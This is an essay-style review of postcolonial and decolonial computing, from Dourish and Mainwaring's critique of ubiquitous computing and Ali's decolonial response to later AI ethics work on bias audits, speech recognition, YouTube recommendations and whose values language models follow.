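A slogan is weak evidence of how a company behaves, and the comparison with raw materials is imperfect because copying information leaves the original in place. Rubber seeds are a closer comparison than rubber, because Brazil still had its trees after seeds were taken abroad in 1876 but lost its control over the crop.

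### Three problems and five strategies

Dourish and Mainwaring consider the colonial impulse an ethical problem because it makes one narrow perspective the standard for all others and denies other people's agency and independent reason. It is also a pragmatic problem, because people who mistake a partial view for a general one cannot allow for its limits, and a conceptual problem, because researchers who look from only one position learn less from what they build.

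One of the five strategies they sketch is to avoid the rhetoric of centre and periphery. Apple prints "designed by Apple in California" on its packaging, but many of the innovations behind the iPhone concern manufacturing and originated elsewhere, and people around the world give the phone their own meanings and uses. They reject even the weaker claim that innovation sometimes arises at the margins, because they think the distinction between centre and margin is inaccurate. But control and profit can remain concentrated in a few places even when ideas come from many. Their position is also hard to reconcile with their account of Kew, which makes sense only if London really was a centre.

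Another strategy, summed up in the slogan "ban the word 'user'", is to engage with people in their own terms. Calling somebody a user, a potential user or a non-user puts the designer's product ahead of that person's concerns. The ban is easy to adopt and may change what a researcher notices. It would not have changed the Indian water-filter project, where the charity had already chosen its product.

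They also ask designers to recognise the particular histories of the places where people make and use technology. For instance, the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases evolved from a French system, and critics complained that it neglected tropical diseases. Dourish and Mainwaring want designers to acknowledge such origins and account for them, because a more abstract scheme would only hide them better. But the example also supports a more modest remedy, in which an international body adds the missing diseases and keeps a common classification.

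The fourth strategy is to coordinate systems without translating every local detail into a global scheme. Network protocols are a partial model. They let machines running different software communicate, but everybody has to adopt the same protocol, and disputes over internet standards show how much central organisation that involves. The authors suggest testing whether a system still works on a local network cut off from global infrastructure. They admit that some coordinated action may be impossible without central agreement. They therefore call the choice between efficiency and autonomy "a value judgement rather than a purely technical consideration". For example, a single patient number lets two hospitals share a record but also makes the patient easier to track. Under this strategy, the designer is responsible for deciding which matters more.

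In their last strategy, they go further and ask how one system could hold several incompatible perspectives. They point to database research in which a schema, the structure that specifies what each piece of data is, becomes one way of interpreting the data instead of part of the data's definition. Two groups could then read the same records using different categories. The authors concede that calling this a direct translation of Haraway's ideas would simplify those ideas "to the point of absurdity". They claim only that working software needs fewer absolute categories than engineers usually assume.

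### Colonial or modernist?

Many institutions that never governed a colony have shared some of these ideas. Dourish and Mainwaring themselves rely on the political scientist James Scott, who described how modern states impose uniform schemes, such as street grids and large-scale agricultural plans, and treat whatever resists as an obstacle. Scott's subject is the modernist state, which can plan this way within its own borders. "Modernist" might therefore describe ubicomp as well as "colonial" does, without suggesting conquest.

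Dourish and Mainwaring briefly acknowledge that the five ideas belong with the broader currents of modernism, but say they chose "colonial" to invoke "a particular dynamic built around historical and geographical specificities", with its own configurations of power, technology and representation.

That answer works for some of the ideas. The flow of knowledge from centre to periphery, progress on behalf of others, and the centre's present as everybody's future all describe a relation between places, which the word "modernist" would leave out. Universal schemes and statistics fit either word. Dourish and Mainwaring define "colonial" as the five ideas, so they can correctly apply it to any field that holds them. Their further claim that ubicomp draws on an older legacy is historical, and resemblance alone does not prove it for any of the five ideas. It would need evidence of how the ideas reached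 Weiser's laboratory. They cite such a history for fingerprinting, but offer mostly parallels for ubicomp. The word "colonial" also brings to mind land seizure and forced rule, which are not part of their definition.

### Ali's decolonial computing

Syed Mustafa Ali, a lecturer in computing at the Open University in Britain, thinks the word "impulse" is too weak. In *A Brief Introduction to Decolonial Computing* (2016), he endorses Dourish and Mainwaring's basic argument but holds that computing as a whole is "colonial through and through".

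Ali starts from the sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein's account of the world economy, in which European expansion from 1492 created a European core and a non-European periphery. Decolonial thinkers add that race, more than capital, became the lasting organising principle of that system. On this view, the institutions and ideas people call modern depended on conquest and slavery from the beginning, so there is "no modernity without colonialism". Ali concludes that computing, because it is modern, is necessarily colonial. If he is right, better ideas about users and laboratories would not remove the problem, because the problem lies in the distribution of power and resources that makes computing possible.

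Ali also criticises postcolonial computing for what it leaves out. He accuses Dourish and Mainwaring of complete silence about race, and says other proponents are also silent about it, speaking of "culture" and "power" instead. They do not discuss reparations either. When they write of responsibility for what "we" built yesterday, he asks who "we" are and where they stand, since the people who built these systems are not the people who were harmed by them. He adds that postcolonial theory tends to neglect economics. He calls it "a Eurocentric critique of Eurocentrism" because it relies on the French thinkers Foucault, Lacan and Derrida.

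Ali also criticises Dourish's 2001 book on embodied interaction, which stressed that people interact with computers as physical beings in a physical world. Ali argues that the body in that account has no race, and that mostly white, male, Western theorists have presented their own kind of body as everyone's. In *Decolonising Computing*, a 2020 talk for Black History Month, he gave the example of soap dispensers that respond to white hands but not to black ones. Ubicomp researchers envisaged devices like these washroom sensors, and someone who tested one only on white hands would have thought it worked.

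In place of postcolonial computing, Ali asks practitioners to consider who and where they are when they design or theorise. Ali also asks them to try to build systems with and for people at the periphery, drawing on those people's own ways of knowing, to reduce the imbalance of power between the periphery and the core.

### How the charges hold up

Ali's charge about race is correct for the 2012 paper, which never mentions race, even when discussing fingerprinting in British India. Irani and colleagues name ethnicity once, in a list of the cultures a person may belong to. The charge is too sweeping for the companion article by Philip, Irani and Dourish, which Ali also cites. They comment on how the OLPC advertisement portrays "children of color", on the Asian women who assemble the laptops, and on a stereotype about Asians in the story of Erin, a business analyst. But they do not analyse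 race as a system that ranks people, which is what Ali has in mind.

None of the three papers discusses reparations. Philip, Irani and Dourish say they want to avoid "regretful contemplation of past biases" and move forward. Ali could fairly take this as a decision not to address past debts.

His complaint about "we" is only half right. Dourish and Mainwaring put the word in quotation marks when they discuss the devices "we" will all carry, and their question about whose day counts as everyday is close to his. But they are less careful about their own "we". They endorse Haraway's demand that researchers account for their position, yet apart from the memory of pink maps, they say almost nothing about how working at a university in California and a laboratory at Intel shaped what they could see.

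The charge about economics fails against the 2010 paper. Irani and colleagues cover Apple's dispute with Unitron in a section headed "Uneven Economic Relations", and they also discuss World Bank loans and mining in Africa. Philip, Irani and Dourish also consider manufacturing, citing an estimate that making a 55-pound computer in 1995 generated 139 pounds of waste and used 7,300 gallons of water. The charge has more force against the 2012 paper, because Dourish and Mainwaring set economic colonialism aside at the start.

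Dourish and Mainwaring cite none of the three French thinkers. They do cite the Māori scholar Linda Tuhiwai Smith on decolonising research methods, but their main sources are European and North American. Philip, Irani and Dourish use Foucault and recommend a design practice that draws on Derrida. A theory's origin is a weak basis for the objection, however, because Ali himself relies on Wallerstein, an American, and on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. The objection is stronger when it concerns whose experience supplies the questions. The 2012 paper is vulnerable to this version because it discusses at length how laboratories imagine other people but includes little from those people themselves.

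The phrase "through and through" is harder to defend. If everything modern is colonial, the description applies to vaccines and trade unions as much as to computers, and it cannot distinguish more colonial designs from less colonial ones. Ali's historical evidence is more specific. In the 2020 talk, he placed Charles Babbage's calculating engines against the background of British imperialism, and cybernetics and the internet against the Second World War and the Cold War. This background does not establish causation, and he said he did not have the definitive answer about how the two histories are connected.

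### Whether computing can be decolonised

Ali put a question mark after the title of that talk to signal "a certain ambivalence, possibly agnosticism" about whether anybody can decolonise computing. He also extended the colonial impulse from ubicomp to computing in general, including artificial intelligence. In *Decolonising computing*, an article that accompanied the talk, Ali (2021) questioned whether computing should have a central place in society at all, even in a decolonial form. He also objected to critics of big data who use colonialism as a metaphor, because they use the violence that colonised peoples suffered to describe the worries of people in rich countries. Dourish and Mainwaring's comparison of Google with imperial London is open to the same objection, though Ali did not direct it at them.

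In *Decolonising Computing*, Ali left open whether computing's link with colonialism is essential or an accident of history that people could in principle break. He argued that the dominant form of computing today has a relentless colonising logic either way. By the time of a later talk with the same title, his doubt had become "increasing pessimism". He still offered principles for people who teach computing, and called for redistribution of wealth, land and technological infrastructure. He also wanted a commitment to "degrowth", which in computing would mean doing some things without computers or data. None of the five strategies that Dourish and Mainwaring propose includes deciding not to build a system.

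## How AI ethics researchers have used the two papers

Since about 2020, AI ethics researchers have applied the vocabulary of postcolonial and decolonial computing to machine learning. Dourish himself did not do this work. Most who cite the 2010 and 2012 papers do so in a sentence or two, to show that the subject has a history. Few have tried the concepts on an actual system.

### Algorithmic coloniality

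In *Decolonial AI* (2020), Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac address AI researchers directly. Mohamed and Isaac worked at the AI company DeepMind, and Png at Oxford. They list both papers, alongside Ali's, as established research, and cite the 2010 paper again when discussing AI policy and technology for development. They do not work through the five ideas, and they take more from the companion article by Philip, Irani and Dourish, adopting its notion of a "tactic" for their own proposals.

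In "Decolonial AI", Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac use *algorithmic coloniality* to mean the continuation of colonial patterns of power through algorithms, which affect who receives resources, how people behave and which groups suffer discrimination. They divide it into oppression, exploitation and dispossession.

Their introductory example of bias is an American program that chose patients for extra medical support. It predicted patients' need from their health spending, and so turned away black patients more often than white ones. Dourish and Mainwaring's phrase "reductive representation" fits this case because the program used a sum of money to represent a person's condition. An engineer could find and correct the fault without knowing any colonial history, but that history helps to explain why the two groups' spending differed.

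Mohamed and colleagues' examples of exploitation include poorly paid workers who label training data, and companies that test products in countries with weak legal protection. They report that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica tested its tools in the 2015 Nigerian and 2017 Kenyan elections, intending to use them later in Britain and the United States. The dates fit Nigeria better than Kenya, whose 2017 election came after the 2016 British referendum and American election. Dispossession covers rules that concentrate power among a few. At the 2019 G20 summit, India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign a declaration on international data flows because they did not see their interests represented in it.

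This analysis relies on a distinction that Dourish and Mainwaring had advised researchers to give up, between metropoles, the centres of power, and peripheries. Mohamed and colleagues admit that it can reduce people's lives to crude pairs such as "the West and the rest", but they keep it. The G20 dispute is hard to describe without it, since some governments could set the terms and others could only refuse them.

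They propose three tactics:

- *Critical technical practice*, an idea from the AI researcher Philip Agre, asks people who build systems to examine the assumptions behind their own technical work. Dourish had co-written a piece about bringing it into HCI in 2004, which Mohamed and colleagues cite.
- *Reverse tutelage* means that the centre learns from the periphery. In one of their examples, the people affected by a program for scoring toxic language exposed its faults, and its makers documented improvements in later versions.
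- *Renewed affective and political communities* would give people the means to contest or reverse a system, and would replace benevolence towards them with solidarity. They name Black in AI and the Deep Learning Indaba, an African network, as groups that already work in this way.

Mohamed and colleagues also criticise the Asilomar principles, the 2017 AI guidelines, which they say concentrated on autonomous weapons and the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across most tasks. They accept that both subjects are critical, but object that the principles did not address whose values they represented or how risks would fall on different societies. This objection is slightly too broad, because one principle is that AI should be compatible with cultural diversity. The main complaint still stands, because that principle does not settle who decides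 what such compatibility requires.

The same question arises in AI alignment, the effort to get AI systems to behave according to intended values. Researchers distinguish the ideal specification, or what people want a system to do, from the revealed specification, or what it actually does. Making the two match does not settle whose wishes the ideal specification reflects.

Mohamed and colleagues build partly on the work of Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, who date the link between computing and colonialism to the 2010 paper. Couldry and Mejias's own theory, *data colonialism*, is about extraction, in which companies capture human relations as data and turn them into a commodity, much as colonial powers took land and labour. Dourish and Mainwaring were concerned with how researchers think. A company could abandon all five colonial ideas they describe and still profit from the data it collected,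 and a laboratory that collected no personal data could still assume that everyone else's future would resemble its own present.

### An audit of Bengali sentiment tools

*The "Colonial Impulse" of Natural Language Processing* (Das, Guha and colleagues, 2024) applies the 2012 paper most directly. Sentiment analysis software scores how positive or negative a piece of text is, and some online platforms use it to help decide which posts to remove. In November 2022, Das and colleagues searched two public software repositories for Bengali sentiment analysis tools and found 13 they could run or rebuild. They compared how the tools treated gender, religion and nationality, because British rule had shaped all three among Bengalis and ended with the partition of Bengal between India and Pakistan.

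The researchers used an existing collection of sentences, most of them in pairs that differed only in the identity they expressed. Explicit sentences named the group, with 25,396 pairs for women and men, 11,724 for Hindus and Muslims, and 13,528 for Bangladeshis and Indians. Implicit sentences relied on personal names, words for relatives or regional vocabulary. Both sentences in one pair meant "I talked to elder sister yesterday", but one used the Hindu word for "elder sister" and the other used the Muslim word. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is most positive, one tool gave the Hindu version almost 0 and the Muslim version 0.99. That pair was not representative, because the same tool favoured Hindus over the whole collection.

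For each tool, Das and colleagues applied the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to the differences between paired scores. The test ranks the differences by size, ignoring their direction, then adds up the ranks that favour each group. If a tool treats the groups alike, the two totals should be about equal. Das and colleagues required a result that chance would produce less than once in 400 tries. They repeated the test on ten separate portions of the data and treated a bias as consistent only if it appeared in at least eight.

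| Groups compared | Tools scoring the first group higher | Tools scoring the second group higher | Tools with no consistent preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Hindus and Muslims | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Bangladeshis and Indians | 10 | 2 | 1 |

Every tool was biased on at least one of the three comparisons. These biases followed divisions that colonial rule had hardened, but their direction does not support Das and colleagues' conclusion that the tools "reanimate" colonial hierarchies. Das and colleagues themselves describe the colonial-era elite as upper-caste Hindus from West Bengal, whose dialect became the standard. Yet ten of the 13 tools favoured Bangladeshis, and the tools with a religious bias split almost evenly over which religion they favoured.

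The developers' backgrounds did not conclusively explain the bias. Das and colleagues knew those backgrounds for only seven tools, six of them made by Bangladeshi men, which is too few to rule out a connection.

They also found that the tools often gave lower scores to sentences that named a nationality than to sentences that implied one through vocabulary. The two groups of sentences had unrelated content, however, so their subject matter could explain some or all of the difference.

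This kind of audit can test two of the five colonial ideas. It bears on universalism because the tools rarely agreed. Of the 78 pairs of tools, only about three on average gave statistically similar scores to sentences about the same group. Anyone who treats a sentiment score as an objective property of a sentence has to explain that disagreement. The audit also bears on reductive representation, because using a different word for "sister" could move a score from one end of the scale to the other. Das and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset was reductive too, since it allowed only two genders, two religions and two nationalities.

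The other three ideas concern relations between a centre and other places. The audit cannot test them because sentiment scores contain no evidence about such relations. Bengali developers wrote all 13 tools, so the case also does not fit the picture of a Western laboratory designing for distant users.

### Speech recognition and YouTube

Cunningham, Mensah and colleagues (2026), in *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition*, discuss each paper in one sentence. They summarise the 2012 paper as a complaint that companies deploy Western systems around the world with little attention to local conditions. The summary leaves out the paper's main subject, the assumptions researchers hold at home.

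Cunningham and colleagues come closer to it when they discuss measurement. Engineers usually judge speech recognition by its word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. This assumes that a single correct transcript exists and that all mistakes matter equally. In Yoruba, high, middle and low tones distinguish words, so software can transcribe the consonants and vowels correctly and still get the meaning wrong. People who switch between Swahili and English in one sentence may also get poor results, because the software is designed for a single language. Cunningham and colleagues propose measuring tone errors separately and asking speakers which mistakes change the meaning or cause offence. They offer a procedure for such audits but no new measurements.

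Escher, Yrysov and colleagues (2026), in *Empire Amplifier*, audited YouTube in Kyrgyzstan. They cite the two papers only in passing, to support the point that methods from rich countries may not suit other places. But they followed the spirit of the 2010 paper by starting from a local worry. In earlier fieldwork with 15 families in the capital, Bishkek, members of the team had heard parents blame YouTube for their children's preference for Russian over Kyrgyz. Of the 74 videos the fieldworkers saw children watch, 70 were in Russian.

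The team wrote programs that imitated YouTube users and ran them on computers inside Kyrgyzstan. Students in Bishkek then labelled the languages in the 10,741 different videos YouTube offered. New users in Bishkek saw Russian and Kyrgyz videos about equally often on the home page. The mix was similar in Kochkor, a village where people rarely speak Russian. Searches mostly returned videos in the language of the search term. But when a term had the same spelling in both languages, as "Minecraft" and "Harry Potter" do, the odds of a Russian result were nearly five times those of a Kyrgyz one.

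Escher and colleagues imitated a child who liked Kyrgyz shows by having a program watch ten Kyrgyz children's videos and then browse for eight steps. Kyrgyz recommendations were the most common at first, but by the last step both English videos and videos without words had overtaken them. Programs that had watched Russian children's videos kept getting mostly Russian recommendations, and those that had watched Kyrgyz videos for adults kept getting mostly Kyrgyz ones. The decline in Kyrgyz recommendations largely disappeared when the program watched Kyrgyz videos for adults before the children's videos, imitating a child who had been handed a parent's phone. Escher and colleagues therefore suggest that families share devices.

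Escher and colleagues describe YouTube as amplifying imperial content. The search results support this better than the browsing test, in which English and wordless videos overtook Kyrgyz ones. But the search results don't show the cause. A shortage of Kyrgyz material probably isn't the cause, since two channels alone have more than 1,300 hours for children. A system that promotes whatever is popular in the region could still produce much of the pattern without favoring Russian. Escher and colleagues answer that a technical explanation would not justify the effect.

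They also tried the audit in Algeria, where they expected YouTube to favour French, but it most often recommended recitations of the Quran. They decided they could not interpret this result without knowing what Algerians were worried about, so their decolonial method was as tied to a particular place as the methods that Irani and colleagues criticised.

### Whose values a language model should follow

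Companies train a large language model on a vast body of text, then adjust its behaviour, for instance by having people judge which of two answers is better. The company's choice of values matters most in this second stage. In *Decolonial AI Alignment*, Kush Varshney (2023), a researcher at IBM, argues that this stage is colonial when a provider treats its own ethics as correct for everyone, which he calls "moral absolutism". He cites Ali as well as Mohamed and colleagues, but neither of the two papers Dourish co-wrote, so any influence of those two papers on his is indirect.

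Varshney objects to companies that offer a model only through their own service, because customers cannot then replace its values. He also objects that companies start from Western moral philosophy, which he says mostly looks for universal principles, and that they express values as explicit instructions, when many traditions teach morality through stories, images or dance. One of his examples of an explicit instruction is Anthropic's to prefer the more ethical answer and avoid racism, sexism and toxicity. He grants that such values seem unassailable at first, but thinks they are too general to settle who benefits or what counts as harm.

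His remedy is openness in three senses: models that others can modify, participation by the communities that will use them, and room for forms of knowledge that Western science has excluded. He draws on a distinction in Hindu thought between common duties, such as telling the truth, and duties that depend on a person's situation. For example, a doctor who values truth may still lie to protect a patient from shock.

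Communities could put this into practice through low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adjusts a model with relatively little computing. A model's weights are large tables of numbers. LoRA leaves a table *W* unchanged and adds a correction, the product of two much thinner tables *B* and *A*, so that the model uses *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers, but a correction of rank 8 needs only 64,000. Communities would share their corrections in a public library, and a controller would choose among them according to the situation. Varshney proposes this system but does not test it, and acknowledges that nobody has benchmarks for harms specific to one context. Jacaranda Health has already carried out a simpler kind of adaptation, retraining Meta's open Llama 2 model on Swahili text for a maternal health service in East Africa.

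The philosopher Iason Gabriel makes the best case for shared standards in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), an article that Varshney quotes. Gabriel agrees that designing AI around a single moral doctrine would impose it on people who reject it. But he looks for principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse, and considers human rights as a candidate. People can agree to forbid torture, for example, without agreeing on why it is wrong.

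Varshney regards the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which Anthropic used in the written principles for its Claude models, as another example of moral universalism. But calling it universalist does not establish which rights a community should be free to drop. Communities also disagree internally, and whoever trains the local correction decides for people who may have little influence. Varshney recognises this danger. He discusses caste oppression and condemns Hindu nationalists for using decolonial arguments to justify hostility to Muslims. A shared minimum would protect people who are vulnerable within their own communities. His scheme keeps common duties such as avoiding harm but allows context to override them, and he does not explain who could stop a harmful exception.

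He also considers the objection that models with few controls are dangerous. He cites a reply that open models add negligible risk, then dismisses the objection as paternalistic. Calling it paternalistic addresses who should decide, but not how much damage these models might do. As he notes, the fine-tuning that gives a model new values can also undo its existing alignment.

Researchers can measure whose values a model expresses, which is part of what is in dispute. In *Measuring the Machine*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Sydney, Johnson (2026) estimates how likely a model is to give each possible answer to questions from the World Values Survey, then compares that spread with the answers people gave in each country. On a question about having homosexual neighbours, the model's answers were closest to those from Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those from the Netherlands. This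 result does not fit the idea that models simply repeat Western opinion, although one question cannot establish a model's outlook. Johnson also found that models were sensitive to small changes in a question's wording. She tested GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, which are several generations old, so her figures are a poor guide to the values of current models.

### Participation

Letting the people affected by a system help design it is another way to decide whose values it follows. In *Participatory AI*, Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025) apply Scandinavian Participatory Design to AI, building on that tradition's principles, which include mutual learning between designers and users, the exploration of alternative futures, and democracy.

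In one of their cases, school students label the sentiment of sentences from Hans Christian Andersen's fairy tales and use the labels to train a language model. The students have to discuss what a sentence conveyed when Andersen wrote it and the different ways it can be read. The makers of the Bengali tools had settled such questions before anyone used their software.

Elmqvist and colleagues acknowledge that Denmark has strong unions and high trust in government, the kind of conditions Irani and colleagues thought Participatory Design depended on. They also accept that no community process can overcome the cost of training the largest models, which can exceed a billion dollars. They therefore concentrate on adapting existing models, where teachers or farmers can influence the data and the rules of use. By then, the company that trained the original model has already made many choices about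 the model's values.

Participation has worked on a larger scale elsewhere. Elmqvist and colleagues describe a project in which people without formal training helped build translation systems for more than 30 African languages. This shows that participatory methods can succeed without Scandinavian institutions, at least when contributors are building tools for their own languages and have no employer to bargain with.
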